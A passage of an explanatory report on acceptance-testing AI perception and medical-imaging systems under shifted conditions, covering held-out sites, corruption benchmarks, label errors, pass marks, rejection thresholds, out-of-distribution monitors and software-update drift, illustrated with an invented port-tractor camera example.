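| Classify breast lesions on ultrasound | 0.953 | 0.803 to 0.809 |
| Detect prostate cancer on MRI | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Assess suspected melanoma of the eye | 0.864 | 0.931 |

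The pancreatic result, from *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, still looks good at 0.920, but the network found only 63.1% of tumours under 2 cm in the United States, compared with 92.1% in Taiwan. A held-out test therefore needs separate results for the cases where a miss matters most, as an internal test does.

The breast ultrasound study, *An interpretable ultrasound-based deep learning system for early breast cancer*, shows why a human comparison helps. The network's AUROC fell by about 0.15, but that of five radiologists fell further, from 0.919 to 0.751 and 0.670 on the two external datasets. The external cases were probably harder for both, so the network's drop isn't evidence of a fault specific to it. The port operator could likewise ask a few people to find the workers in its rainy night recordings.

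Suleman and colleagues reviewed six studies, including the prostate one, and found a median AUROC loss of about 0.03, much smaller than many of the losses in the earlier review. Six studies are too few to show that the problem has shrunk. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* reports that every model tested did worse on two external datasets, with an average loss of 0.12. *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer*, a 2026 review of networks that predict whether treatment has eliminated a tumour, found that internal scores rose slightly between 2019 and 2026 while external scores drifted down. Later studies may have used harder external data, but a buyer who looked only at internal scores would have concluded that the networks were steadily improving.

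The eye result, where the external score was higher, comes from the review *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma*. The reviewers suggest that the higher score may reflect differences between the two groups of patients. Scores barely changed in the review's other two externally tested studies.

A network that passes at another hospital may still fail when the image changes slightly. AuntMinnie's *New study questions reliability of bone age AI* reports on a network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray. The network did well on external data but gave inconsistent answers after simple image transformations of a kind that occur in clinics. Artificial changes and held-out sites can expose different faults, so the operator has reason to test with both.

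### Corruptions that are no longer unfamiliar

ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019, applies four families of corruption to ImageNet photographs: noise, blur, weather and digital faults. Each corruption comes in five strengths. The tester has every picture with and without the corruption, so any change in the model's output must come from the corruption. Michaelis and colleagues wrote code that applies the same corruptions when testing object detectors for driving. Other datasets corrupt lidar data in similar ways.

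Synthetic tests can overstate how well a network performs on real streets. For example, artificial rain adds streaks to a photograph but not the raised hoods and umbrellas that appear in real rain. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) points to WILDS, a collection of ten real-world datasets, where large performance gaps remained even for methods that excelled on synthetic tasks.

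Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C has a second problem. It was a fair test of unfamiliar inputs as long as developers trained on clean ImageNet pictures, but many current networks are trained on huge collections of web images, which already include blurred, noisy and badly compressed ones. So a high score may show only that the network's training data included such pictures.

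The paper introducing LAION-C, a new test, gives three kinds of evidence, using LAION, a public collection of web images. Searching LAION for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions easily turned up similar pictures. The difference between LAION and ImageNet-C, measured by the Fréchet Inception Distance, was about 40, compared with about 70 between LAION and LAION-C. The scores of current networks had levelled off on ImageNet-C but still varied widely on LAION-C.

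LAION-C contains six distortions that are rare even on the web. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of small pictures, and another covers it with stickers. The other four are shifted horizontal strips, bent vertical lines, overlapping geometric shapes, and a checkerboard of light and dark squares. The scores of nine networks trained on LAION had a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points, compared with about 10 on other common tests.

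The third kind of evidence is the weakest. Li and colleagues treat difficulty as a sign of unfamiliarity, but they had adjusted the distortions so that, at the highest strength, either people or a standard network could only guess, and this partly explains the low scores. The image search and the distance measurement are better evidence that ImageNet-C has become familiar.

They also tested 19 people, who classified 11,400 distorted images in a laboratory. The best networks matched or beat the best person on most distortions. So at least some web-trained networks seem to cope with distortions they have probably never met, and familiarity with the distortions doesn't fully explain their progress on ImageNet-C.

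The port operator benefits if the camera's network has already trained on thousands of foggy pictures, because fog is in the yard's ODD and the camera needs to work in it, however the network learned to. But a good score in fog is then not evidence of how the network will perform in conditions absent from its training data. LAION-C has the opposite limitation, because it tests conditions that are new to the network, but a tractor's camera will never record a worker as a mosaic of small pictures.

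### Checking the labels

People who are hard for a camera to see are also hard for a labeller to see. Suppose 500 people appear in the rainy night recordings and the labellers overlook the 25 least visible. The camera misses 15 of those 25 and 5 of the other 475. Its true miss rate is 20 in 500, or 4%, but the measured rate is 5 in 475, or about 1.1%. The test would also count 10 correct detections as false alarms, because the labellers overlooked those people.

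A second labeller working from the same dark images may overlook the same people. The operator can more safely establish who was there by other means, such as having volunteers walk planned routes or recording the scene with a thermal camera at the same time. Abrecht and colleagues note that poor labels can make a network look worse as well as better, so the operator should also check a sample of the apparent misses before blaming the supplier.

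### Keeping the test away from developers

Abrecht and colleagues recommend a hold-out set that the developers never receive. Even if the images stay secret, developers can still learn about them from the results by submitting repeated versions and keeping whichever scores better. Ten years of this practice on ImageNet left the ranking of networks almost intact, but a small set of rainy encounters could be easier to exploit than a huge public collection.

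Direct training on a test condition has a much larger effect. To check that their distortions were solvable, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large network trained on LAION on more than 336,000 images with the same distortions.

| Test images | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Undistorted photographs | 99.8% | 99.2% |

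Li and colleagues suspect that the retrained network relied on spurious features, and they advise against using LAION-C for training. They cite a similar problem with ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues found that some training methods that seemed to improve robustness did well only because the distortions they added resembled those in the test.

The port operator wants the supplier to train for the conditions in the contract, and telling the supplier how many people the camera missed in each condition is enough to guide improvements. For the final decision, the operator needs a reserve test set that it has never used for feedback, and it should replace that set once a supplier has seen results from it.

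The supplier should also state how it chose the version it submits. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine training methods on seven groups of datasets and argued that a method without a rule for selecting models is incomplete. Under equal conditions, carefully implemented ordinary training did as well as the best specialized method. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* attributes most previously reported gains to inconsistent testing. If a supplier chose its version using recordings from the operator's yard, the yard is no longer a held-out site for that product.

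### When two tests favour different methods

A carefully guarded test can still measure the wrong thing. Bell and colleagues compared published results for methods meant to stop networks from relying on spurious features. Each method was scored by its accuracy on the worst group, such as land birds photographed over water. The best method on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with land and water backgrounds, was the second worst on NICO++, a collection of objects in varied settings. A developer who relied on either test alone could have chosen a method that does badly on the other.

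They propose three requirements for a valid test of this kind. The table compares Waterbirds with ImageNetBG, a test built around image backgrounds, on each requirement.

| Requirement | Measure | Waterbirds | ImageNetBG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training does clearly worse on some groups | Standard deviation of accuracy between groups | 12.7 points | 0.7 points |
| The test separates the methods | Standard deviation of worst-group accuracy between methods | 5.3 points | 2.2 points |
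| Similar tests agree more than dissimilar ones | How quickly agreement falls as tests become less alike | 0.41 | 0.03 |

ImageNetBG fails all three. MultiNLI, a language test, fails only the third, and Bell and colleagues add that its creators designed it for a different purpose.

To judge which tests are alike, they train two networks. One learns in the ordinary way, and the other gives extra weight to small groups, which discourages it from using the spurious feature. They then compare how probable each network considers the right answers for the worst group:

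K = log (probability from the reweighted network / probability from the ordinary network)

A high K means that the spurious feature accounts for much of the task's difficulty. K is 1.32 for Waterbirds but −0.47 for NICO++, where discouraging the model from using the feature doesn't help. The two tests give different results at least partly because they measure different kinds of difficulty.

Bell and colleagues recommend choosing a method by its results on the valid test whose K is closest to that of one's own data. This approach gave the best result, or tied for it, on five of eight datasets. The gains were mostly small, and on one dataset the recommended method scored 72.3%, while the method chosen by averaging over all valid tests would have scored 80.0%. The approach also requires labels for the spurious feature, which a buyer may not have.

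These requirements suit a test that ranks methods, while an acceptance test has a slightly different purpose. If every camera finds all the people in the rain, the test fails the second requirement because it doesn't separate the cameras, but the result is still evidence that each camera works in the rain. However, if an old camera known to struggle in the rain also gets a perfect score, the recordings are probably too easy. The operator can also check agreement by comparing the results from two sets of rainy recordings made by different people in different weeks.

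### Conditions that nobody listed

Sceptics can object that passing a test on a few unfamiliar conditions proves little about the rest, because such conditions are unlimited. Abrecht and colleagues agree that the variability of the open road is practically infinite and say that nobody can anticipate every rare case.

Because of this objection, an acceptance test can't show that a camera is robust in general, but it can support narrower claims. If the camera missed nobody in 299 independent encounters in rain after dark, that is useful evidence about its performance in those conditions, even if it fails in others. Most of the harm in the yard may also come from a few conditions, which the operator can identify from its accident records and weather data.

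Combinations of properties are harder to cover. If six properties, such as light and clothing, can each take four values, there are 4,096 combinations. But there are only 240 pairs of values from different properties, and each combination contains 15 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen combinations can include every pair at least once. Testing these would reveal a camera that always fails for crouching people in the rain, but might miss one that fails only when those people also wear dark clothes. One recording per pair is also too few to give a useful estimate of a miss rate.

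Some unfamiliar inputs don't belong to any class the network was trained on. Spratling argues that developers should test these separately, along with images that show nothing recognisable. For the yard, this means including images of objects such as a newly delivered machine or a torn tarpaulin, even though no person is present.

The operator can estimate how much its list leaves out. If it sorts a random sample of encounters into kinds, the share of future encounters that will be of a kind not yet seen is roughly

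number of kinds seen exactly once / number of encounters

Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate. If 12 kinds occurred exactly once in 2,000 encounters, about 0.6% of future encounters would be of a new kind. A camera that missed all of those people would use more than half of its 1% limit. The estimate depends on how finely the operator sorts the encounters, and it applies only while the yard stays as it was during sampling. Clothing changes and cameras age, which is one reason ISO 21448 requires developers to keep monitoring vehicles after release.

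## Setting pass marks under shifted conditions and counting rejected inputs

After testing several cameras in several conditions, the port operator has a grid of miss rates and needs a rule for turning it into a decision. In this invented example, dry daylight accounts for 90% of encounters, dry darkness for 7% and rain after dark for 3%.

| Camera | Missed in dry daylight | Missed in dry darkness | Missed in rain after dark | Average, weighted by exposure |
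|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 0.25% |
| B | 0.3% | 1.5% | 2.5% | 0.45% |
| C | 0.1% | 0.5% | 8% | 0.37% |
| D | 5% | 5.2% | 5.5% | 5.03% |

Camera C fails badly, but only in the rain, while camera D is poor in all conditions. The operator could write any one of four pass marks into the contract, and each would give a different shortlist.

| Pass mark | Cameras that pass |
|---|---|
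| At most 1% missed in every condition | A |
| At most 1 percentage point more missed than in dry daylight | A and D |
| At most 3% missed in the worst condition | A and B |
| At most 1% missed on average, weighted by exposure | A, B and C |

### What each pass mark permits

The main advantage of using the same limit in every condition is that the operator doesn't have to know how often it will rain. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so a camera that meets the limit in every condition also meets it under any mix of them. Patel and Jung add that this holds only if each condition looks the same in operation as in the recordings. The disadvantage is that the operator has to turn down camera B, and can't buy any camera if none is as good as A.

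A 1% limit on the worst condition would be the same rule. A looser limit is a different rule, and here the operator sets 3% because it can tolerate somewhat worse performance in the rain. The result then depends on how finely the operator divides the conditions. Splitting rain after dark by clothing might reveal a group with a much higher miss rate, but more groups also mean more chances of an unlucky result. With ten conditions and 100 encounters in each, a camera that misses 1% of people everywhere has about a 17% chance of missing at least four people in at least one of them, and so failing the 3% limit.

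The weighted average is the sum of each condition's exposure multiplied by its miss rate. For camera C, this is

90% × 0.1% + 7% × 0.5% + 3% × 8% = 0.365%

Patel and Jung cite two published methods that work this way. Salay and colleagues divide a misperception rate among separate conditions, and CUBICS weights its estimate for each operating situation by how often that situation is expected to occur. The average also corresponds most closely to the 1% limit that the operator derived from its tolerable rate of injuries, because that limit covers all encounters together. But the average allows a high miss rate in a rare condition. Camera C could miss 29% of people in rain after dark and still pass. The average also changes with the weather. In a wet winter with 75% of encounters in dry daylight, 10% in dry darkness and 15% in rain after dark, camera C's average rises to 1.3%, above the limit.

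A Swiss breast screening programme provides a real example of an average hiding poor performance on one machine. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran a commercial AI program on 22,673 breast X-rays from three makes of machine. The program scores each X-ray from 0 to 100, and with a single threshold of 23 it flagged 83.8% of the cancers. It flagged 90.5% on the Siemens and GE machines but only 65.7% (23 of 35) on the Philips machine. The Philips machine was a common source of images, having taken a quarter of the X-rays.

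A limit on the drop alone is the weakest of the four pass marks. Camera D passes because it is almost as bad in daylight as in the rain. It would miss about 500 of the 10,000 people the fleet meets in a year, compared with 45 for camera B, which fails. Expressing the drop as a ratio makes this problem worse. If the contract allowed the miss rate to no more than double, camera A would fail because its rate more than quadruples, from 0.2% to 0.9%, and only camera D would pass. The ratio that Corso and colleagues use to measure robustness has the same problem. Developers can still use the drop to see which conditions need more training data, but a buyer also needs an absolute limit on the miss rate.

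### A limit for each manoeuvre

In *When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) used a limit on the drop in performance to test Alpamayo R1, a driving model that takes in camera images and outputs a path for the car and a short written explanation. They measured the average distance between this path and the correct one. They ran 1,996 driving clips first with clean images and then with eight disturbances: random pixel noise at four strengths, darker images, brighter images, and fog at two densities.

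The model passed at a given noise strength if its average error stayed less than 15% above its error on clean images. Across all clips, it passed at strength 50 but not at 70, the highest strength tested. The results for individual manoeuvres ranged from 30 to 70. The last column of the table gives the share of severe failures among the cases where a disturbance changed the model's explanation.

| Manoeuvre | Clips | Error on clean images | Error limit under noise | Strongest noise passed | Severe failures |
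|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping in lane | 213 | 1.31 m | 1.51 m | 50 | 2.9% |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 1.75 m | 2.01 m | 50 | 3.0% |
| Passing | 177 | 1.54 m | 1.77 m | 70 | 3.3% |
| Turning right | 40 | 3.11 m | 3.58 m | 70 | 6.8% |
| Obeying a stop signal | 302 | 2.47 m | 2.84 m | 70 | 11.8% |
| Crossing an intersection | 344 | 2.12 m | 2.44 m | 70 | 8.8% |
| Nudging to the right | 7 | 1.94 m | 2.23 m | 30 | 13.6% |

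The limit is loosest where the model is least accurate. On clean images, the model's error on right turns is more than twice what the rule allows for lane keeping under noise, yet right turns pass at the highest noise strength. The noise even seemed to improve right turns, which Priyadershi and Frtunikj attribute to the small sample of 40 clips. A limit in metres for each manoeuvre, based on how much room the road leaves, would not loosen where the model is less accurate.

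They conclude that a single noise limit of 50 is needlessly strict for four of the manoeuvres, but the evidence is uneven. When they repeatedly resampled their clips, the model met the error limit at noise strength 70 in 97.5% of the samples for right turns and 86.6% for passing, but in only 58.0% for intersections and 56.2% for stop signals. The single noise limit also depends on a narrow failure at strength 70, where the average error over all clips with a classified manoeuvre was 2.214 metres, five millimetres above the error limit of 2.209.

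Priyadershi and Frtunikj's results on severity are a better argument for separate limits. The model changed its explanation in about a third of the disturbed runs. In those runs, its path moved 5.3 times as far from the original path as when the explanation stayed the same. The researchers sorted these cases into six bands by the size of the change and counted the top two as severe. Stop signals have a looser noise limit than lane keeping, but four times the share of severe failures. The researchers suggest that traffic lights remain visible through heavy noise, so failures are rare, but that a wrong switch between stopping and proceeding changes the path a lot.

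Under a pass mark for noise alone, stop signals would therefore count as one of the safer cases. But the severity bands measure only how far the path moved, and nobody checked whether any of these paths would have led to a collision. The study also covers just one model and one dataset.

### Using a threshold in another condition

Many detectors can reject detections with high uncertainty. The supplier has to choose the rejection threshold, and one that works in clear weather may not work in rain. Patel and Jung tested this with lidar detectors that each combine four networks. Each detector computes two uncertainty values for every car it reports. One rises when the networks' boxes differ more in position and size, and the other rises when their confidence scores for the car are lower. A detection whose uncertainty exceeds the threshold does not reach the motion planner.

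Their target caps the share of wrong detections among accepted detections, averaged over frames. Before computing any results, they set three target limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, and two exploratory limits of 5% and 10%.

To choose a threshold, testers start with the strictest candidate and loosen it step by step. At each step, a statistical test on part of the recordings must show that the share of wrong detections is within the limit, and testers keep the last candidate before the first failure. The threshold then meets the limit with 95% confidence, but only on data like those recordings. Testers then apply the same threshold in another condition and calculate a confidence interval for the share of wrong detections there. The intervals in the table are invented examples for a limit of 1%.

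| Outcome | Example interval | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | 0.3% to 0.8% | Use the threshold, provided that enough real cars still reach the planner |
| Not applicable | 1.4% to 2.6% | Choose another threshold, restrict where the vehicle may drive, or add a safeguard elsewhere |
| Not determined | 0.6% to 1.5% | Record more independent data and treat the condition as unverified |

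Patel and Jung transferred thresholds in both directions between near and far cars, between clear weather and rain, and between the KITTI and nuScenes datasets, each of which had its own detector.

When each recorded sequence was counted as one sample, the data could not show whether any of the target limits was met. The only definite results were five passes on nuScenes at the exploratory limit of 10%. Rain data were especially scarce, with 9 to 12 recordings in each test. Under the zero-failure bound, even 12 recordings with no wrong detections would show only that the share of recordings with a wrong detection is below about 27%, at the confidence level Patel and Jung use for this test.

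Counting frames instead gives many more definite outcomes, which overstate the evidence but can still suggest where thresholds may fail. At the 1% limit, a threshold based on box position and chosen on nuScenes failed on KITTI in all five random divisions of the data. At the same limit, thresholds also failed after two changes of distance, in one division for one change and three for the other, but not after any change of weather. At the exploratory 10% limit, thresholds for at least one of the two uncertainty values failed in at least four of the five divisions after a move to far distance or rain.

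The thresholds that still met the 1% limit after a move kept at most 29% of the detector's correct detections, a share called *retention*. The move explains little of this loss, because thresholds chosen in the same condition reached a median retention of at most 33%. These detectors were not good enough for a 1% limit. On nuScenes, they found only 40% of the labelled cars before any threshold was applied, so at 29% retention only about 12% of the cars would reach the planner. Patel and Jung trained those networks for about half the usual time, and a commercial detector should do better.

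### Why the separation score gave no warning

Developers often judge an uncertainty value by its AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong detection gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. Patel and Jung found that a threshold can fail in a new condition even if the AUROC does not fall.

| Change of condition | AUROC before and after | Share of wrong detections before any threshold |
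|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | 0.915 to 0.845 | 34% to 76% |
| Near to far, nuScenes | 0.729 to 0.655 | 19% to 51% |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes | 0.844 to 0.856 | 33% to 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 0.749 to 0.905 | 35% to 55% |

AUROC fell as distance increased. In rain it rose slightly, even though the share of wrong detections among the accepted ones went from 9% to 17%. This is possible because AUROC does not depend on the proportion of detections that are wrong. Suppose a threshold rejects 90% of wrong detections and 20% of correct ones. If 33 of 100 detections are wrong, it accepts 3.3 wrong and 53.6 correct ones, so 5.8% of the accepted detections are wrong. If 42 are wrong, that share rises to 8.3%, although the threshold separates right from wrong equally well. In the rain recordings, the way wrong detections were spread over frames also contributed to the increase.

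The threshold set on nuScenes failed on KITTI for another reason. The detector separated correct from wrong detections much better on KITTI, but its uncertainty values were lower, so the old threshold accepted 25% of the wrong detections instead of 8%. The rain result comes from only 24 recordings, and the rainy and clear scenes also differ in location and traffic, so rain may not be the cause. Even so, a supplier who reports only a stable AUROC has not shown that its threshold still works.

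Choosing a separate threshold for each condition can compensate for shifted values. In the Swiss programme, a threshold of 16 for the Philips machine raised the share of cancers flagged from 65.7% to 77.1%, still well below the share for the other machines. Blum and colleagues consider withdrawing the AI from such machines. They chose each threshold on the same X-rays they used to test it, so the measured improvement may be too large. On a vehicle, separate thresholds also require the system to detect which condition it is in. It can get the distance from a detected box, but it needs a sensor to detect rain, and that sensor can be wrong.

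### Passing by rejecting nearly everything

Patel and Jung point out that a detector can meet their target by accepting almost nothing, because a frame with no accepted detections counts as having no wrong ones. If the detector accepts detections in only one frame out of 200, the average share of wrong detections is at most 0.5%, which is within the 1% limit even if everything it accepts is wrong. One of the thresholds moved from KITTI to nuScenes passed in nearly this way, with retention close to zero.

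Rejecting images can also let a yard camera pass. The camera might have a monitor that rejects images unlike its training data. Suppose the operator tests three monitor settings on 1,000 encounters with people in the rain.

| | Monitor off | Moderate setting | Extreme setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters accepted | 1,000 | 800 | 10 |
| People missed among those | 50 | 8 | 0 |
| Miss rate on accepted encounters | 5% | 1% | 0% |
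| People missed if the tractor stops after a rejection | 50 | 8 | 0 |
| People missed if the tractor ignores the rejected image | 50 | 208 | 990 |

The miss rate on accepted encounters is lowest at the extreme setting, but whether that setting is safe depends on what the tractor does after a rejection. If it stops, the camera's mistakes endanger nobody, but it will probably keep stopping in the rain. If it discards the image and drives on, even the moderate setting is four times as dangerous as having no monitor.

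The contract therefore has to specify what happens after a rejection, and it should define the miss rate over all encounters, including rejected ones. It also needs a limit on rejections when nobody is there. The 1,000 encounters can't be used to measure these rejections, because stopping was the right response in every one. The operator has to run the monitor in an empty yard on an ordinary wet night and count how often the tractor stops.

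Patel and Jung recommend a similar second target for lidar detectors, a minimum share of labelled cars that must reach the planner. They note that a stricter threshold accepts fewer false detections but misses more real cars, and that a missed car can be more dangerous than a false detection.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

The monitor would be most useful if it rejected exactly the images that the perception system would get wrong. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors look for unfamiliar images instead. Even a perfect OOD detector would reject a snowy image that the system handles well and accept an image from an ordinary afternoon in which the system misses a crouching person.

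Most OOD detectors measure unfamiliarity only indirectly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) divides the common methods into two groups. One group measures how far the network's internal features for an image lie from those for the training images, and the other measures how uncertain the network is about the label.

The first kind fails when the network never learned the features that would reveal the difference. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a small network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Training hadn't required it to tell dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped, and a distance-based detector scored an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Larger networks trained on ImageNet had the same problem to a lesser degree. Even a classifier trained on labelled examples of both familiar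 and unfamiliar images couldn't fully separate them using the networks' features. Keeping only the most useful features raised the AUROC of a distance-based detector by more than 10 points on average, but the best features for one kind of unfamiliar image were worse for others, so a developer can't choose them without knowing what the unfamiliar images will look like.

The second kind doesn't distinguish unfamiliar inputs from ambiguous ones. The network may be unsure about a half-hidden person in the supplier's own yard, although the scene is familiar. It may also confidently report a person when it sees a torn tarpaulin with a similar enough outline. Li, Lu and colleagues argue that larger networks, extra training examples and combinations of methods don't remove these problems, because training a classifier only on familiar classes doesn't require it to learn what sets other things apart.

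Their criticism applies fully to a supplier who claims to detect unfamiliar inputs, but it matters less to a buyer, who mainly wants to avoid errors. For that purpose, the network's uncertainty about its label is reasonable to measure, and rejecting an ambiguous image from a familiar yard may be correct. The buyer has to worry about confident mistakes, because neither kind of detector reliably catches them.

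Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, propose testing both abilities together. Each image gets one score for familiarity and another for confidence in the answer, and the system accepts it only if both are above their thresholds. They then calculate

precision = correct answers accepted / all inputs accepted

recall = correct answers accepted / all familiar inputs

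and combine the two into an F1 score. A system that rejects nearly everything gets a very low recall and so a low score, which closes the loophole.

A network's ability to spot unfamiliar images can conflict with its ability to recognise its own errors on familiar ones. Li, Sha and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-100 in the ordinary way and another with CutMix, which pastes parts of training images into each other. The CutMix network was slightly more accurate and better at spotting handwritten digits as unfamiliar, but worse at recognising its own errors on familiar images. The ordinarily trained network had the better combined score. In their wider tests on OpenOOD, a standard out-of-distribution benchmark, adding a familiarity score helped noticeably when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training data, but only marginally when they were similar.

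An OOD monitor may help least with unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training data, such as a worker in an unusual jacket, which are the port operator's main concern. The combined score also has two faults as a pass mark. First, it counts every accepted unfamiliar input as an error, which is right for an object with no correct label but wrong for a person in the snow whom the camera detects. Second, it uses whichever pair of thresholds gives the best result on the test data. A product has to fix its thresholds in advance, and Patel and Jung's results suggest that they may not work under different conditions. Counting missed people and needless stops at fixed thresholds would be a better test for the yard.

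### When a passed test lapses

Thresholds can also stop working when nobody has touched the AI. Between 2016 and 2019, a screening service in the Grampian region of Scotland X-rayed the breasts of about 56,000 women. Researchers later ran a commercial AI reader called Mia on the images to see how many women it would have called back for further tests. (Radiologists call this share the recall rate, which has nothing to do with recall as the share of objects detected.)

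With the threshold its maker had set in advance, Mia would have called back 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% the service had called back. The maker used some of the Scottish images to set a new threshold, and this revealed a sudden jump at four of the five X-ray machines. The jump coincided with an update of the machines' software from version 1.7 to 1.8.

| | Software 1.7 | Software 1.8 |
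|---|---|---|
| Women Mia would have called back, by month | 8.3% to 13.2% | 23.8% to 38.6% |
| Women the first human reader called back, by month | 3.8% to 6.9% | 2.5% to 7.9% |

Mia had not changed. The four machines received the update at different times, and the rate at each jumped after its own update, so a change in the patients is unlikely to have been the cause. The human readers were not noticeably affected, so nobody at the service would have had reason to suspect the images.

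The maker then set one threshold for each software version. On images not used to set these thresholds, Mia's call-back rate fell from 48.3% to 13.0%, still more than double the first reader's 5.4%. Mia would have called back 277 of the 303 women with cancers found at screening, compared with 298 under the old threshold and 261 for the first reader. The new thresholds would have spared many healthy women further tests but missed 21 cancers that the old threshold caught.

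Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, had the same problem with Google's AI reader. They set its thresholds using images from around 2016 and ran it at two London screening services in 2023 and 2024, without letting it influence care. They wanted its call-back rate to be at most 2 percentage points above the first human reader's.

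| | First threshold: AI / first reader | Adjusted threshold: AI / first reader |
|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% / 3.8% | 6.7% / 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% / 5.3% | 10% / 4.7% |

After the adjustment, service 1 met the target and service 2 was still far from it. The AUROC was 0.98 in both the older images and live use, so it again did not show that the threshold had stopped working. Kelly and colleagues suspect several causes, including newer machines. In their older data, the AI had called back 10.9% of women X-rayed on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those X-rayed on an older one.

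A developer can't easily prepare for every software version. In the large mammography dataset described in *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* (2026), one combination of versions on an older Hologic model accounts for 45.8% of the examinations, while versions 1.7 and 1.8 on the newer model account for only 1.8% and 2.5%. Makers of approved AI products also regularly release new versions, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (2026).

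The port operator should therefore record exactly which camera, camera software, network, thresholds and yard the pass applies to. A change to any of these can invalidate the result. If the supplier updates only the network, the operator can run the new version on its reserve recordings. If the camera's own software changes, the operator has to make new recordings, because the old software produced the existing ones.

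The operator can also update one tractor first and compare it with the others for a few weeks, much like the accident of timing that exposed the problem in Scotland. Comparing stops per hour is easy because nobody has to label images, and Kelly and colleagues used the call-back rate in the same way while they waited for diagnoses. But a stop count is better for finding needless stops than for finding missed people. If the updated tractor stops less often than the others, its camera may have become better at ignoring crates, or it may have started to miss people. The operator has to repeat some of the staged encounters to find out which.

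## Replacing, supplementing or combining the two criteria

Three suppliers have now each offered the port operator a new detector for its tractors. In the operator's yard, 90% of encounters happen in clear weather, 8% in rain and 2% in low sun. All three suppliers trained their detectors mainly on clear-weather recordings, so rain and low sun are the unfamiliar conditions. The numbers are again invented.

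| Detector | Missed in clear weather | Missed in rain | Missed in low sun | Average, weighted by exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2% | 4% | 15% | 0.80% |
| B | 0.6% | 1% | 2.5% | 0.67% |
| C | 1.5% | 0.9% | 2% | 1.46% |

The operator will accept an average miss rate of at most 1%, a limit it derived from its tolerable rate of injuries. The miss rate must also be at most 3% in rain and at most 3% in low sun.

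| Rule | Detectors that pass | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| At least 99% found in clear weather | A and B | A |
| At most 3% missed in rain and in low sun | B and C | C |
| Average of at most 1%, and the 3% ceilings | B | B |

Each of the first two rules rejects one unsuitable detector but ranks the other first. Of the 10,000 people the fleet meets in a year, detector A would miss 80, including 62 in rain or low sun. Detector C would miss 146, including 135 in clear weather, and detector B would miss 67.

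Detector A does meet the 1% average, but only while low sun stays rare. If low sun rises to 5% of encounters and clear weather falls to 87%, A's average is

87% × 0.2% + 8% × 4% + 5% × 15% = 1.24%

### The case for relying on accuracy

Two large studies of image classifiers come closest to recommending accuracy on familiar data as a sufficient guide. Miller and colleagues wrote that where accuracy on familiar and shifted data rises together, developers "can focus on a single metric". Wenzel and colleagues advised anyone who wants a more robust model to focus on reducing its errors on familiar data. Both were advising people who build models, but an operator needs a miss rate, which a good ranking of models does not provide. Wenzel and colleagues also warned against substituting artificially corrupted images for real out-of-distribution data, so they evidently saw a need for real data.

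Teney and colleagues recommend tracking several measures. Out-of-distribution accuracy can peak before in-distribution accuracy does, so a developer who wants robustness has to raise in-distribution accuracy at some stages and give some up at others. The developer can't tell which stage they have reached without out-of-distribution data.

*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) gives some support to the accuracy position by disputing the common view that neural networks work well up to some boundary and then break. Lohn tested five standard networks on a thousand ImageNet pictures altered in ten ways, including blur, noise, darkening and black patches, at ten strengths each. In many cases accuracy declined gradually as the alterations grew stronger. He also compares published results for a speech recogniser with those of human listeners. On clean recordings, the recogniser got 5.2%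 of words wrong and the humans 5.8%. On noisy ones, the recogniser's accuracy fell further than the humans' but did not collapse, with error rates of 21.6% and 11.8% respectively.

If performance declines gradually, a detector that is excellent in clear weather should still be decent in light rain, but its miss rate can be many times as high. Detector A finds 99.8% of people in clear weather, 96% in rain and 85% in low sun. This would look like a gentle slope on a graph running from 0 to 100%, but the detector's miss rate is 20 times as high in rain as in clear weather, and 75 times as high in low sun.

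Lohn's results also count against using a single measure. Two of his networks were comparatively robust to changes in brightness, and two others to noise. Many small patches, resembling falling snow, degraded performance more than one large patch covering the same share of the image. A buyer would have to know which disturbances to expect before choosing a network.

### The case for replacing accuracy

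The opposite position is that the operator should drop the accuracy threshold and test only in unfamiliar conditions. Its main premise is that selecting for accuracy can favour fragile systems, as happened with a program for telling bears from dogs. The program treated snow in the background as critical evidence for a bear, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of US experts. A practical argument is that if every serious candidate scores above 99% in clear weather, another clear-weather test will not distinguish between them, and the money is better spent on recordings in low sun.

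Teney and colleagues, whose work supports the premise, do not go this far, and the results for detector C are a reason not to. It detects fewer than two more people a year than B across both unfamiliar conditions, but misses 81 more in clear weather. The National Academies describe a related problem in training, where a single model built to withstand every change in conditions may be so conservative that it performs poorly.

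Once suppliers know that buyers test only in rain and low sun, they have a reason to give up clear-weather performance for small gains in those conditions, much as carmakers designed their braking systems for the tests they faced. A supporter of replacement could argue that no sensible supplier would sell detector C, since good clear-weather performance is easy to achieve. That is probably true as long as buyers still check it.

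### Average cases and worst cases

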